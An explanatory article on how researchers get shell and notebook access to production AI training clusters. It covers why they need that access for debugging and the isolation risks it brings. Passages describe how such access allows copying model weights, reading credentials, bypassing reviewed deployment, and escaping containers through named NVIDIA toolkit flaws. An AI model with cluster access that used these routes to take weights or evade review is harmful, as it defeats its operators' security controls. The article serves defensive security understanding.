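# Researcher shell and notebook access to production training clusters

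## What does a login on a training node give a person?

A training cluster is a large group of GPU servers on a fast network that together run one or more training jobs. GPUs (graphics processing units) do most of the arithmetic in modern AI, and each job produces model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. A production cluster trains models meant for use. Researchers often log in to its servers or open a notebook there while a job is running, because that is the quickest way to find out why the job has stalled or gone wrong. The same access can let a person read the weights, alter the run and reach other people's work.

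### One job, from the queue to a checkpoint

A node is one server in the cluster. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open-source language models, describes a typical node with eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs (141 GB of memory each), two ordinary processors sharing about 1.6 TB of memory, and eight network adapters, one per GPU.

Researchers usually submit jobs from a login node, which Virginia Tech ARC's *Slurm Overview and Quick Reference* describes as the entry point to a cluster, instead of starting them by hand on the training nodes. A scheduler, such as the widely used open-source program Slurm, decides who gets which nodes and when. According to 2018 slides by SchedMD, the company that maintains Slurm, a job waits in a priority-ordered queue, receives processors on one or more nodes, and then starts "steps" inside that allocation. The main step of a training job is the training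 program itself, which usually starts as one process per GPU, each with a number called its rank. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an operational report on a 504-GPU cluster, describes 60 eight-GPU nodes set aside for training and three more kept as spares. With one process per GPU, a job across all 60 training nodes would have 480 ranks.

The same report describes one training iteration. Each GPU computes a forward pass, in which the model makes predictions on a batch of text, and a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change. The eight GPUs in a node exchange partial results over NVLink, a direct connection between them. The nodes then pool their proposed changes (the gradients) over the InfiniBand network in an AllReduce, which returns the combined result to every node. An AllReduce is a collective operation, a data exchange in which every rank of a group must take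 part, so one slow node slows the whole job and one missing rank stops it. The job may then hang, neither failing nor making progress, while several hundred GPUs wait with no error message to explain why.

Hardware faults are routine at this scale, so the job regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and training state from which it can restart. The *K2-Horizon* team saved one about every 250 steps, with each rank writing its own piece (a "shard") to the cluster's file system. They deleted older checkpoints over time but kept milestone copies, usually every 5,000 steps, and a scheduled job copied finished checkpoints to Amazon S3, a cloud storage service. So the weights of a model in training exist at least in GPU memory, in files that the nodes can open, and in a cloud account.

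### Four ways in

The oldest route is SSH (Secure Shell), the standard program for logging in to a remote Linux machine. It gives the user a shell, an interactive command line on that machine. Many Slurm clusters limit SSH logins with a module described in SchedMD's *pam_slurm_adopt*. When someone connects to a node, the module refuses the login unless that person has a job running there. If they do, it attaches the session to the job, so that the session counts against the job's resources and ends when the job ends. The module always admits root, the account with full control of a machine.

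Administrators have to switch on the module that controls where a person may log in and for how long. CoreWeave, which rents out GPU clusters, warns that compute nodes accept SSH by default in version 8.0 and later of SUNK, its product for running Slurm, and that any user with a registered key can log in to any of them until the customer configures the module. Even when it is on, the module does not restrict the commands a person types.

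Many clusters run jobs inside containers, which are isolated process environments that share the host's operating-system kernel, the core program that controls the hardware and enforces permissions. Kubernetes, a system that starts and manages containers across many machines, has a command, `kubectl exec`, that opens a shell inside a running container. The user needs permission from the Kubernetes control system but no SSH key. In the Kubernetes beginner's tutorial *Get a Shell to a Running Container*, the reader uses such a shell to list the running processes and attached disks, then downloads and installs a network-capture tool. The installation needs no further password because the shell in this example runs as root inside the container.

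A notebook also gives a person a shell, though it looks more limited. Jupyter, the usual notebook software, shows the user a web page of code cells and their results, while a server process on the node runs the code. The server also offers a terminal in the browser, which is a shell. The Jupyter developers write, "The whole point of Jupyter is arbitrary code execution." Their security guide advises administrators to treat permission to use a notebook or a terminal as equivalent to having nearly every other permission on the Jupyter server. A secret token protects the login by default, but everyone who gets in has full access to the Jupyter server unless an administrator adds finer limits.

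The last route, through Ray, hardly resembles a login. Ray is a framework that spreads Python programs over many nodes. It includes a dashboard for watching the cluster, a service for submitting jobs and a client for working interactively from a laptop. According to Ray's *Security*, anybody who can reach the network ports of these services can run arbitrary code on the cluster. Ray does not distinguish a tuning experiment from malware. Since version 2.52.0 it has supported a login token, which its developers recommend using with a closed network, not instead of one.

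In all four routes, a program on the node accepts text from a person and executes it under some account, and the operating system checks each action against that account's permissions. The kernel applies the same checks to an instruction to open a checkpoint file whether it came from an SSH session, a notebook cell or a submitted job. The routes differ in who can get in, which account the code runs under and what record remains. These differences matter a good deal for detecting misuse, but much less for what a person can do once inside.

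### What the account can reach

A login on a training node lets a person reach the cluster's file system, which is attached so that the job can read its data and write its checkpoints. Anyone whose account can read those files can copy them with an ordinary command, without knowing how the model works. Anyone with write permission can also replace them. In many teams, the researcher's own account launched the job and owns its files, so permissions that keep outsiders out don't restrict the researcher.

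A login can also give a person access to the memory of running processes. Linux presents each process's memory as a file, and Linux man-pages' *proc_pid_mem(5)* states that opening it requires passing the same check as attaching a debugger. A training process's memory holds the batch of training data in use, the run's settings and any secrets it has loaded.

Copying the weights takes an extra step because during training they are in GPU memory, which does not normally appear in the process's ordinary memory. A copy of the ordinary memory may therefore contain no weights. But the training process can copy anything from the GPU to disk, as it does with the weights at every checkpoint, and anyone who can make it run a few extra lines of code can get the same copy. Each node holds a whole copy of the model if the team splits it only across that node's eight GPUs, but only a fragment if the team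 splits it across many nodes.

Credentials are the keys, passwords and tokens that a job uses to identify itself to other services. An upload job like the one in *K2-Horizon* needs some credential for Amazon S3. Jobs often receive such secrets as environment variables, which are named values that a process gets when it starts, and one line in the Kubernetes tutorial prints all of a container's variables. Outside containers, an account can normally read the same values for its own processes from a file that Linux provides. A stolen key may be more useful than the session in which it was found, because it can keep working from another machine after the login has ended.

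Finally, a login gives a person the node's network access. The node can connect to the other nodes of its job, to storage and often to the scheduler. Kubernetes' *Multi-tenancy* notes that by default all pods (groups of one or more containers that run together) in a cluster may communicate with each other, and that their traffic is unencrypted. Some nodes can also reach the open internet. The tutorial's shell downloads its packages from there, and a node that can download a package can often send files out the same way.

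### Debuggers, and the difference root makes

A debugger attaches to a running process to inspect, pause or alter it. On Linux, debuggers do this through a kernel function called ptrace, which Linux man-pages' *ptrace(2)* describes. One process, the tracer, attaches to a thread of another, the tracee. The tracer can stop the thread, read and change its memory and registers (the small stores inside the processor that hold the values in use), and let it resume.

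The everyday use of a login is harmless debugging. *Process Hang*, an NVIDIA troubleshooting guide, recommends attaching the debugger gdb to a stuck training process by its process number and printing the Python call stack, the list of functions the program was running when it stopped. This takes two commands and often shows the researcher the line of code where the process is waiting. But the function that reads the stack can also write memory, so anyone with permission to read a process's stack also has permission to change its memory. Attaching a debugger can also disturb a healthy run, because while it pauses one rank, the other ranks wait for that rank at the next collective operation.

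Roughly, the kernel lets an ordinary account attach only to processes of the same user, and a common security module narrows that further. These limits do not apply to root. The general rule in the Linux man-pages' *capabilities(7)* is that processes with root's identity bypass all kernel permission checks, while the kernel checks other processes by user and group. Root on a node can therefore read every user's processes and local files there and attach to any job.

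An ordinary login on a training node is often enough to read or change the model that the person is helping to train. Ordinary accounts are more or less safe on a shared university machine, but on a training cluster their power depends on which account runs the job. If researchers launch runs under their own names, each of them has full power over their own runs without root. If a team shares one account, every member has that power over every run. Root is more serious because it adds access to other people's work and the ability to switch off or edit the machine's own logs. Root inside a container falls between an ordinary login and root on the host, because it controls everything in the container but the host's kernel separates it from the rest of the machine.

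### Reviewed code and live commands

Code normally reaches a production system through review. An engineer proposes a change, a colleague reads it, and an automated system builds and deploys the approved version. Google (2024), in an account of how it protects its production services, describes a strict form of this, in which a control called Binary Authorization for Borg requires production software and job settings to come from peer-reviewed code. (Borg is the company's cluster manager.)

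Commands typed into a shell can change a running service without changing its reviewed configuration. In the Kubernetes tutorial, the reader uses a shell to write one line of text into a folder that a running web server uses, and the server immediately starts sending out that text. The server's software is unchanged, and a colleague who reviewed the original configuration would find no trace of the new page. Google warns of more serious risks on a production service, where someone with a shell could change how a running task behaves, steal credentials, or use them to keep long-term access. Google also says code run this way is hard to audit. Notebooks have the same problem, since a user can run a cell, delete it and save the file without it.

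Unrecorded commands make it harder to vouch for a finished model. A provenance record is a signed statement of the code, data and settings used to make a model, and an unrecorded command during the run can make it false. Attestation is a hardware-signed report of what software a machine or protected environment started with and in what mode, so it does not by itself cover commands typed later.

### Words for narrower access

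Tenant isolation means keeping the users, teams or customers of a shared cluster from reaching each other's work. The Kubernetes developers describe it as a spectrum, from "soft" isolation between teams that mostly trust each other to "hard" isolation between parties that do not. They caution that containers give weaker separation than virtual machines, which each have their own kernel. Ray can run several jobs in one cluster but does not isolate them, so any isolation has to be provided outside Ray.

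With just-in-time access, a person requests access for a stated purpose and receives it for a short time, instead of having standing permission. Google's version, access on demand, requires a second person's approval and typically lasts less than a day. An access broker is a service between the user and the machine that checks, forwards and records what the user does. Google calls its brokers safe proxies, and most staff use them to run approved commands without shell access.

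Break-glass access is emergency access that bypasses the normal route and that the organisation logs and reviews afterwards. Google keeps one form of it for when its own controls have locked everyone out. It stores the SSH keys offline on tamper-resistant hardware, lets a single employee use them without approval, and logs a complete transcript of the session.

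## Why do researchers log in to running training jobs?

Large training jobs stop several times a day, and the error message, if there is one, may point to the wrong machine. Automated tools now handle most of these stops. Researchers log in to find faults that the tools cannot locate, and to run experiments in which each step depends on the result of the last.

### How often large runs fail

The best-known count comes from Meta. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers 54 days of training a model with 405 billion parameters (another word for weights) on about 16,000 GPUs. The job stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of these stops, and the other 419 were unexpected, which is about one every three hours. Meta put roughly 78% of the unexpected stops down to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Faulty GPUs caused 148, more than any other category. (The paper's table gives this as 30.1%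 of the total, but 148 of 419 is 35%.)

Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, cite a hardware failure every 2.78 hours for the same run. That figure matches 54 days divided by all 466 stops, including planned ones, but hardware alone stopped the job about every four hours. They also counted about 55,000 incidents across 778,135 training jobs on ByteDance's clusters over three months. Most came with a clear error message, but 5,506, or about 10%, were hangs.

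*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives newer figures from Meta. A recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, or about nine a day at eight GPUs per server. On the same measure, the Llama 3 run had about 3.8, and the 504-GPU cluster in *From Detection to Recovery*, with 17 failures in 55 days, had about 4.9. The teams did not all count the same things, so the comparison is rough, but Meta's servers seem to have become more reliable. Salpekar and colleagues attribute the improvement to fixes for specific GPU faults and the quick removal of malfunctioning GPUs.

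Bigger clusters can cancel out that gain. Salpekar and colleagues give one failure every 18 minutes for 100,000 GPUs. Scaling their 32,000-GPU rate to that size would give one about every 50 minutes, so either servers fail more often in the larger cluster or the two figures count different events.

### One missing rank out of eight

Hangs show most clearly why a log may not be enough. A hung job writes nothing to its log until a timer runs out, which can take 30 or 60 minutes, according to Wan and colleagues. Even then, the message may be misleading, because the first rank to report the timeout may be a healthy one that was waiting for the missing rank, as Wang (2026) explains in *SCOUT*.

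Suppose a small job runs ranks 0 to 3 on node A and ranks 4 to 7 on node B, with one GPU per rank. At step 1,200, rank 5 requests its next batch from shared storage and never receives a response. The other seven ranks finish their computation, enter the AllReduce that pools the gradients, and wait for rank 5.

The log ends with the result of step 1,199. When the timer runs out, the first error comes from rank 2, which is healthy and runs on node A. The fault is on node B. If the researcher trusts the error message and replaces node A, the new job will lose a good machine and still include the faulty one.

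Instead, the researcher logs in to both nodes and looks up the process numbers of the four training processes on each. They then run py-spy, a tool that prints the Python call stack of a running process, on all eight. Laid side by side, the stacks look like this:

| Rank | Node | Where the process has stopped | Which part of the program called it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | AllReduce | combine gradients |
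| 1 | A | AllReduce | combine gradients |
| 2 | A | AllReduce | combine gradients |
| 3 | A | AllReduce | combine gradients |
| 4 | B | AllReduce | combine gradients |
| 5 | B | read file | load next batch |
| 6 | B | AllReduce | combine gradients |
| 7 | B | AllReduce | combine gradients |

Rank 5 is the missing rank. Its stack also shows what it was doing, so the researcher can check the file and node B's connection to storage. Seven of the eight stacks show only a waiting process, so no single stack would have been enough, and the researcher needs to run a command on every node of the job. Pausing the processes to read their stacks does no harm here, since the job has already stopped.

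On a real cluster, researchers collect stack traces from many processes at once. *Diagnosing Hangings and Deadlocks in Multi-Node Multi-GPU Python Programs* (Bekman and Foreman, 2024), a guide for people who train models, gives a single Slurm command that runs py-spy on all 40 nodes of a job and writes one file per node, as well as versions that work over SSH. If the Python stack ends where the program calls compiled code, py-spy can also print the compiled functions, as can gdb, the debugger NVIDIA recommends for stuck processes. If that fails, the guide suggests saving the process's entire memory to a file to examine later.

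Many systems do not let an ordinary user run py-spy on a process that is already running. Bekman and Foreman usually recommend sudo, which runs a command as root. For users without sudo, they suggest asking an administrator to switch off the kernel setting that blocks the tool. They warn of "possible security implications" but think the risk is lower if the node cannot be reached from the internet. Isolating the node does reduce the risk from outsiders, but it helps less when team members share one account, because the setting also limits what one of that account's processes can do to another.

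Comparing stacks does not always work. *Flare* (2025), a paper on diagnosing training failures, distinguishes a hang like the one above from a hang inside the communication itself, where all ranks stop in the same AllReduce with identical stacks. The researcher then has to look at the state of the GPUs and the network between them. Bekman and Foreman point out that one rank may be stuck in the first pass of a loop and another in the second, while both stacks show the same line of code. Py-spy also cannot attach to a process that has stopped responding altogether, which can happen after a serious hardware fault.

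### Slow nodes and late data

A slow node may produce no error at all. The log shows every step getting longer, but not which rank is responsible. Time spent in collective operations is a useful clue, but it is easy to misinterpret. Salpekar and colleagues look for the GPU with the lowest total, because the slow GPU joins last and spends little time waiting for the others. Someone without such measurements has to compare temperatures, clock speeds and network error counts across nodes, or run the same small test on each.

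The operators in *From Detection to Recovery* did not record the speed of each step. They spotted slow nodes only when one training session ran slower than another. To keep a suspect node out of the next run, they started a small job on it so the scheduler would skip it. Three of the 63 nodes accounted for more than half of all exclusions.

The program itself may also cause a slowdown. Wang cites a five-month trace from another group in which slow ranks affected 42.5% of jobs and wasted 10.4% of the allocated GPU time. According to *From Detection to Recovery*, that group mainly blamed uneven division of work and pauses while the program cleaned up memory, rather than faulty hardware. In such a case every node would pass a hardware check, so the researcher has to see what the slow process is doing.

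Sometimes the GPUs are waiting for data. The data loader, which reads training text from storage and passes it to the GPUs, often uses helper processes. Wan and colleagues found that looking only at the main training processes is therefore not enough. *Mycroft* (2025), a paper on tracing communication faults, collects py-spy stack traces from all the relevant Python programs and arranges them in a grid by rank, partly to find stuck data loaders and checkpoints.

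Some data stalls cannot be found by logging in to a single node. In the run described in *From Detection to Recovery*, start-up took more than eight hours instead of minutes. Tests on two to four nodes had not shown the problem, the training log showed only that start-up was late, and each node's traffic looked normal. The engineers found the cause by putting measurements from the program, the scheduler, the network and the storage system on one timeline. The program was meant to read large blocks in order, but 60 nodes together were sending the storage system many small, scattered reads. After the engineers changed the files and the storage settings, start-up took less than eight minutes.

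### Wrong numbers

In silent data corruption, a hardware fault produces a wrong result without raising an error. *TrainSDC* (2026) notes that the damage may appear only later, as a jump in the loss (the measure of the model's prediction error) or a failure to improve. It may also stay hidden while making the final model worse. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) reports short spikes, lasting changes to the weights, and NaN ("not a number") values, which spread through later calculations.

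Engineers cannot tell from the log where a numerical error began, because AllReduce mixes one rank's wrong value into the result that every rank receives. Someone has to check the individual machines. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, 37 interruptions came from corruption or other numerical errors, and Salpekar and colleagues traced them to seven servers. Each investigation took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion suddenly jumped by more than ten million. The engineers identified the server that held those parameters and ran diagnostic tools on it.

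A machine can pass a diagnostic test and still silently corrupt data. Wan and colleagues report that NVIDIA's diagnostic tool catches only 70% of these faults in ByteDance's clusters, and that one case took more than eight hours of stress testing. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) found that the errors occur unevenly over time and differ between faulty nodes. It also cites Google's estimate of one such event every week or two during Gemini training. Even after the team finds the machine, the newest checkpoint may already contain corrupted numbers, so they have to find an earlier clean one.

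A sudden loss spike can come from bad data in the batch, a learning rate (the size of each weight update) that is too high, a bug in the code, or a GPU returning wrong numbers. Of four NaN cases in ByteDance's largest jobs in one month, Wan and colleagues traced three to the infrastructure and one to the researchers' code. The log usually records the loss as a single number for the whole job. To tell the causes apart, a researcher may want the batch itself, the gradients of each layer and the weights before and after the spike, and the program may have saved none of them. The team also has to judge whether to skip the batch, change a setting or go back to an earlier checkpoint. The Llama 3 team, however, saw few loss spikes and never had to step in to correct them.

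### Crashes, drivers and the links between GPUs

ByteDance had 5,567 cases in which a job ran out of CPU memory, about 10% of all its incidents. The process that died is usually easy to find, and Wang lists out-of-memory errors among the failures that identify it. Finding out why memory ran out is harder, because Linux kills the process without giving it a chance to record what it was doing. The researcher may need to watch memory use on the node as it climbs towards the next crash, including memory used by the data loader's helper processes.

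With other memory errors, it is less clear who should act. Wan and colleagues counted 62 cases of illegal memory access, in which a program uses memory it should not. They traced 41 to the researchers' code and 21 to the infrastructure. The symptom was the same in both groups, but a fault in the code requires a change to the program, while a fault in the infrastructure may require a new machine.

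GPU faults often leave a numbered code, called an XID error, in the node's kernel log, which is separate from the training job's log. This is a good reason to look at the node, but of 21 failures that *From Detection to Recovery* examined, only 10 came with a code that identified the node and the time. The other 11 were hard to locate automatically.

The links between GPUs can fail just as quietly. *NCCL Hangs and Multi-Node Training Stalls Caused by Failed nvidia-fabricmanager* (Lulla, 2026), a support guide from the cloud company Crusoe, describes jobs that hang at start-up without a clear error. (NCCL is NVIDIA's library for collective operations.) Direct links between GPUs depend on a background service, and if it fails on one node, the whole job stalls. The job's log stops after some routine set-up messages, and the failure appears only in the status of the service on the affected node.

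In a current support guide for a common kind of hang, Lulla instructs readers to check the service on every node in the job, restart it where it has failed, and run a small test on two nodes before starting the full job again. The guide lists SSH access to the nodes and "sudo or root privileges" as prerequisites, so readers need to be able to log in to every machine in the job and have full control of it.

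### How much of this needs a person

Going by published figures, the largest companies rarely need a person with a shell. The Llama 3 team needed significant manual intervention only three times in 54 days, and automation handled everything else. Salpekar and colleagues report much the same for their newer job, with the main exception being numerical errors, which make up 37 of the 678 interruptions they classify (5.5%). Across 19 ByteDance jobs on at least 9,600 GPUs each, removing a machine resolved 33% of failures, simply retrying resolved 23%, and reverting to older code resolved 9%.

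Smaller teams and teams on new clusters rely more on people to recover failed jobs. In *From Detection to Recovery*, people handled 17 of the 21 recoveries. Automatic retries got training going again in 4 of 12 attempts, and most of the failures had software or network causes that a restart could not fix. One job failed 30 times in a row. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes training a family of language models on a cluster that was not yet in regular service, where the team had to submit a new job by hand after every interruption. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) found that developers usually restarted jobs by hand because the training software could not recover by itself.

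A manual restart does not require a shell on a training node, though, because the person can resubmit the job from the login node. None of these figures counts logins, so they only indirectly indicate how often someone needs to log in. The Llama 3 figure could also leave out a lot, since "significant" may not cover a ten-minute login to confirm what a tool has suggested.

The need to log in seems greatest when a fault is new. Wan and colleagues find their methods for working around poor diagnosis most valuable when a cluster has just received new hardware, and less necessary as the diagnostic tools mature. According to an undated abstract for a Meta talk at @Scale, a conference series on large computer systems, experts can spend hours on a single collective-operation timeout, and non-experts may never find the cause. Meta's engineers investigated these timeouts for a year before writing a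 decision tree and instructions for others to follow. Meta also had good recording tools for its Llama 3 run, including PyTorch Flight Recorder, which keeps a history of recent collective operations.

Timeouts accounted for 7 of the 419 unexpected stops in the Llama 3 run and 61 of the 678 in the newer job. A timeout is a symptom, so listing it as its own category suggests that the engineers had not assigned these stops to a more specific fault. Even if only a small share of stops need a skilled person, they could still add up to regular work on a large cluster.

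### Research that is not fault-finding

Researchers also interrupt healthy jobs on purpose. At ByteDance, they did this 9,582 times in three months to change code or data, and these interruptions made up 17% of all incidents. Wan and colleagues call training a large model "akin to a scientific experiment". Teams change the mix of data during the run, extend the length of text the model can handle, and replace slow parts of the program. Settings that work well in small tests often work poorly at full scale, so engineers have to measure the real job and adjust it. Over a run of one to three months, such changes made ByteDance's two production jobs 1.25 and 1.58 times as efficient as at the start.

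Changes of this kind do not need a shell. In those two jobs, all 51 planned changes to code or data went through ByteDance's update system. The system stops the training processes, applies the change, restarts the processes on the same machines and records every modification.

Exploratory work is harder to fit into such a system. Suppose a researcher finds that the latest checkpoint has become worse at arithmetic. They may load it, compare its answers to some questions with those of an older checkpoint, and then examine one layer because of what they saw. They cannot submit the whole sequence as a job in advance, because each step depends on the result of the last. A notebook suits this work because it keeps the model loaded between questions, and large models are slow to load. *From Detection to Recovery* reports that loading the checkpoint and data for a full training session took 33 minutes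 on average. If every question needed a new job, even a fraction of that delay would limit how many questions a researcher could ask in a day.

Examining a large model takes a copy of the checkpoint and several hundred gigabytes of GPU memory, and the training cluster has both. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 405 billion parameters takes up about 810 GB, which is far too much for a laptop and fills most of the memory of a node with eight H200 GPUs. The work does not require access to the live job, but it is often easiest to do on the same cluster as that job, with an account that can read the same files.

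## How does a shell weaken the isolation between users of a cluster?

Researchers who explore a checkpoint in a notebook usually share the cluster with other users. Several barriers isolate users' work from each other, but training teams relax some of them for speed. A person with a shell can use any connection this leaves open, including those the training program never uses. Flaws in the software that runs containers can remove another barrier.

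### Who the tenants are

In an AI laboratory, the tenants are teams. One may be training the next model while others run evaluations or small experiments. The laboratory may want to let only a few people copy an unreleased model. On a university cluster, the tenants are research projects, whose members include students and outside collaborators. In a GPU cloud, they are customers who don't know each other and may be competitors.

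A laboratory that rents its cluster needs one set of barriers around the whole company, which the cloud provider maintains, and another between its own teams. A researcher's shell mainly weakens the barriers between teams, since the researcher is already inside the company's.

The outer set can fail too. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that rates GPU clouds, tested 32 clusters from 25 providers between April and July 2026. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) reports that some of them exposed information about other customers, including banks, universities, AI laboratories and a national intelligence agency. It describes individual cases and gives no failure rate, and SemiAnalysis sells research on these companies. Still, SemiAnalysis used only publicly known flaws and configuration errors, and says it confirmed the fixes or received written confirmation from the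 providers.

### Six barriers

| Barrier | Purpose | What large training jobs change |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler | Decides whose jobs may share a node | Jobs take whole nodes, which helps isolation |
| Container | Hides the node's other processes and files | Containers get direct access to GPUs and network adapters |
| Kernel | Checks what each account may do | GPU drivers run inside it |
| Network partition | Stops one tenant's nodes from contacting another's | All nodes of a job exchange data freely |
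| Storage permissions | Decide which accounts may open which files | Every node attaches the same file system |
| Control plane | Decides who may start, inspect or delete jobs | Helper programs manage GPU software on every node |

The control plane is the set of central programs that accept requests and manage the nodes. In Kubernetes, it can include admission policies, which reject jobs that request too much access, such as full control of the host.

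### What training jobs loosen

A container gets access to the node's GPUs through the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, a program on the host. NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) describes a set-up in which a Kubernetes plug-in turns each job's request into a list of GPUs and the toolkit accepts only that list. This keeps a container away from its neighbours' GPUs. But with GPU access, a program in the container can send instructions to the GPU driver, which runs in the host's kernel, so a flaw in the driver may let the program escape the container.

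Such flaws are common. On 30 September 2026, NVIDIA disclosed 98 in its GPU display driver and rated 63 of them high severity, according to Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026), a Japanese news report. The count covers both Windows and Linux, so it overstates the risk to a training cluster.

An ordinary GPU program may also be able to attack the hardware. TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* describes GPUThor, a method from the University of Toronto that corrupts values in GPU memory and can give an unprivileged program root on the host. The researchers demonstrated it on four workstation cards, whereas the H200s in a training cluster use a different type of memory. With error correction on, the attack forced one of the workstation cards to reset about every two hours, which would be easy to notice.

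Many training jobs also use host networking, where a container uses the node's network connections directly instead of getting its own virtual one, as it normally would. This avoids a layer of software and makes the fast adapters easier to use. But it also lets the container reach services on the node that accept only local connections, and some tools for filtering container traffic no longer apply.

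InfiniBand, the cluster's fast network, separates tenants with partition keys, numbers that determine which machines can see each other. In one cloud, the provider had given the SemiAnalysis testers a new partition but left the default one active. They could list 532 machine names and connection points, some of which named other customers, and they stopped there. In another cloud, the testers could see 80 nodes but could not run a basic connection test between their own four. Even a correctly configured partition usually covers a whole customer, so a laboratory that rents an entire cluster may have all its teams in the same partition.

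Shared file systems rely on permissions, and teams often make datasets and checkpoints readable to a large group so that any node can load them. In common set-ups of NFS and Lustre, two widely used network file systems, the storage server also accepts the user identity that each node reports with a file request. Administrators can make the server refuse requests from root, but someone with root on a node can usually switch to another user's identity and repeat the request.

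Some launchers, the programs that start a job's ranks, log in from one node to the others over SSH. The account needs a key that every node accepts so that no one has to type a password. A researcher on one node can use the same key to log in to the others. This is harmless if the key works only on that job's nodes, but some clusters allow much wider access. Nanos and colleagues found a provider that had set up shared root logins across a customer's cluster, and the provider's own key gave it root on every node.

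### What a live person adds

A training program uses only a small part of what its account can do. It reads certain files, writes checkpoints to one folder and contacts the other ranks. Its cloud storage credential may cover a whole storage area because that was easier to set up. The program uses only its own folder there, so a reviewer who reads the code will see nothing wrong. But a person with a shell in the job can use the same credential to list the whole area and open another team's checkpoints.

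Google explains that members of a production role (an identity under which programs run) can read, write or delete all the data that the role owns, and can run code with its authority. Reviewing a program therefore limits what that program does with the role, but not what a person who has joined the role can do.

A person exploring a system can also follow up on what they find and combine faults that don't look especially serious individually. In one cloud, the SemiAnalysis testers could see the names of other customers' projects on a shared Kubernetes cluster. This led them to look further, and they found software more than two years out of date and a management service on each node that they could reach from the internet. In an afternoon, they built a demonstration that ran commands in a second customer's environment, which was also theirs. The provider eventually fixed the faults.

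A user could do much of this exploration without a shell, by submitting jobs that run the same commands and reading the output. On clusters where nobody reviews submitted code, probably including most university clusters, a shell mainly makes exploration faster. It matters more where an organisation reviews the code of its production jobs, because a user with a shell can skip that review and still have the job's access.

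### Flaws in NVIDIA's container toolkit

A user can exceed the job's permissions through a container escape, in which a program gets out of its container and onto the host. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit has had several flaws that allow this. They matter because the toolkit runs with high privileges on the host and many GPU clusters use it.

In September 2024 NVIDIA disclosed CVE-2024-0132, a security flaw in its Container Toolkit that scored 9.0 out of 10 for severity. The toolkit checked a resource before using it, but the resource could change in between. The Hacker News' *NVIDIA Container Toolkit Vulnerability* (2024) quotes NVIDIA's explanation that, in the default configuration, a specially made container image (the package of files from which a container starts) could gain access to the host's files. CERT-EU, the EU institutions' security team, warned in *Critical Vulnerability in NVIDIA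 Container Toolkit* (2024) that a rogue user could take complete control of the host.

NVIDIA's first fix, in version 1.16.2, was incomplete. According to iThome's *容器逃逸* ("Container Escape"), a Taiwanese news page, the security company Wiz revealed this in February 2025, after helping NVIDIA close the remaining gap. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23359*, the record for the remaining flaw, lists every version up to 1.17.3 as affected, so a cluster whose administrators had promptly installed the first fix was still exposed. The record includes a US government assessment from April 2025, which notes demonstration code for the flaw but no attacks.

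Wiz researchers then found CVE-2025-23266, which also scored 9.0. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* traces it to a program that the toolkit runs on the host, with high privileges, to prepare each container's access to the GPUs. That program accepted settings from the container image, which the user controls, so a malicious image could take over the host. Wiz reported the flaw in May 2025, and NVIDIA published its bulletin in July. Version 1.17.8 of the toolkit prevents the container's settings from reaching that program.

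The most exposed organisations were cloud services that let customers run their own containers on shared GPU machines, where one customer could have read or altered the others' data and models. But Wiz cautions that any environment where users can load container images of their choice is at risk, even if it does not face the internet. Many research clusters fit this description, and Nussbacher (2025), in *Yet another Nvidia security issue*, passed the warning on to an Israeli academic computing list the day after Wiz published it.

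Another flaw followed in July 2026. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) rates its severity at 8.5, based on a difficult attack that requires only a low-privileged account. Like the 2024 flaw, it involves a gap between when something is checked and when it is used. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* lists version 1.19.1 as the fix and offers no satisfactory workaround for those who cannot update.

Updates do not always reach the machines. Nanos and colleagues tested for the 2025 flaw a year later and still escaped from containers and gained root at several providers. Those providers ran the containers inside virtual machines, so the testers controlled only a virtual machine, and they did not try to break out of it. Wiz also concludes that a shared system needs at least one barrier stronger than a container.

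To exploit the flaws of 2024 and 2025, an attacker had to start a container from a specially made image, so a shell inside an existing container was not enough on its own. Researchers often have permission to start containers from images they choose, because they need to change the software their experiments use.

Kernel flaws are different because an attacker may be able to use them from inside a container that is already running. Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* cites 5,976 Linux kernel flaws published so far in 2026. Most are probably of little use to an attacker, since the kernel's developers give CVE numbers to a very wide range of bugs. The article describes one that could give root to a user who already had permission to administer the network. Administrators grant some containers that permission, but a training container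 may not need it.

### When a job has the whole node

A large job usually takes all eight GPUs on each of its nodes, so someone who escapes from its container will find no other tenant's processes there. This protects against the theft of data from a neighbour's memory, and it wastes almost no capacity because large jobs need whole nodes anyway. Notebooks and small experiments do not get this protection unless the scheduler reserves the entire node, because a notebook that uses one GPU leaves the other seven for other people.

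Tenants on separate nodes can still be exposed to one another through the systems those nodes share. The nodes may all attach the same storage, and a person who gains root on one may be able to impersonate any user to the storage server. They are also on the same network, where a wrong partition key can expose hundreds of machines. They often share a monitoring system too, and Nanos and colleagues found a provider whose customer dashboard used a key that could read every customer's logs.

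Each node also holds credentials for the control plane, and the helper programs that manage GPU software may hold more powerful ones. Someone with root on the node can take both. What they can do with these credentials depends on how carefully the administrators have limited them.

Finally, different tenants may use the same node at different times. Many GPU clouds use NVIDIA's BlueField cards, which connect a server to the network and contain a small computer with its own operating system. The provider may rely on that computer to keep customers separate. By default, the card trusts the server's administrator, who is often the customer in a cloud that rents out whole servers. Reinstalling the server's operating system does not clean the card, so one customer's changes to it could remain for the next. Nanos and colleagues checked a few providers and found the connection between server and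 card open on at least one host. They recommend closing it and reinstalling the card's software between customers.

Leading AI laboratories avoid some of these problems by renting entire clusters of bare-metal servers, which have no virtual machine layer from the provider, and generally giving the provider read-only access. This better isolates each laboratory from outsiders but does little to isolate its teams from one another.

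### Google's workload security rings

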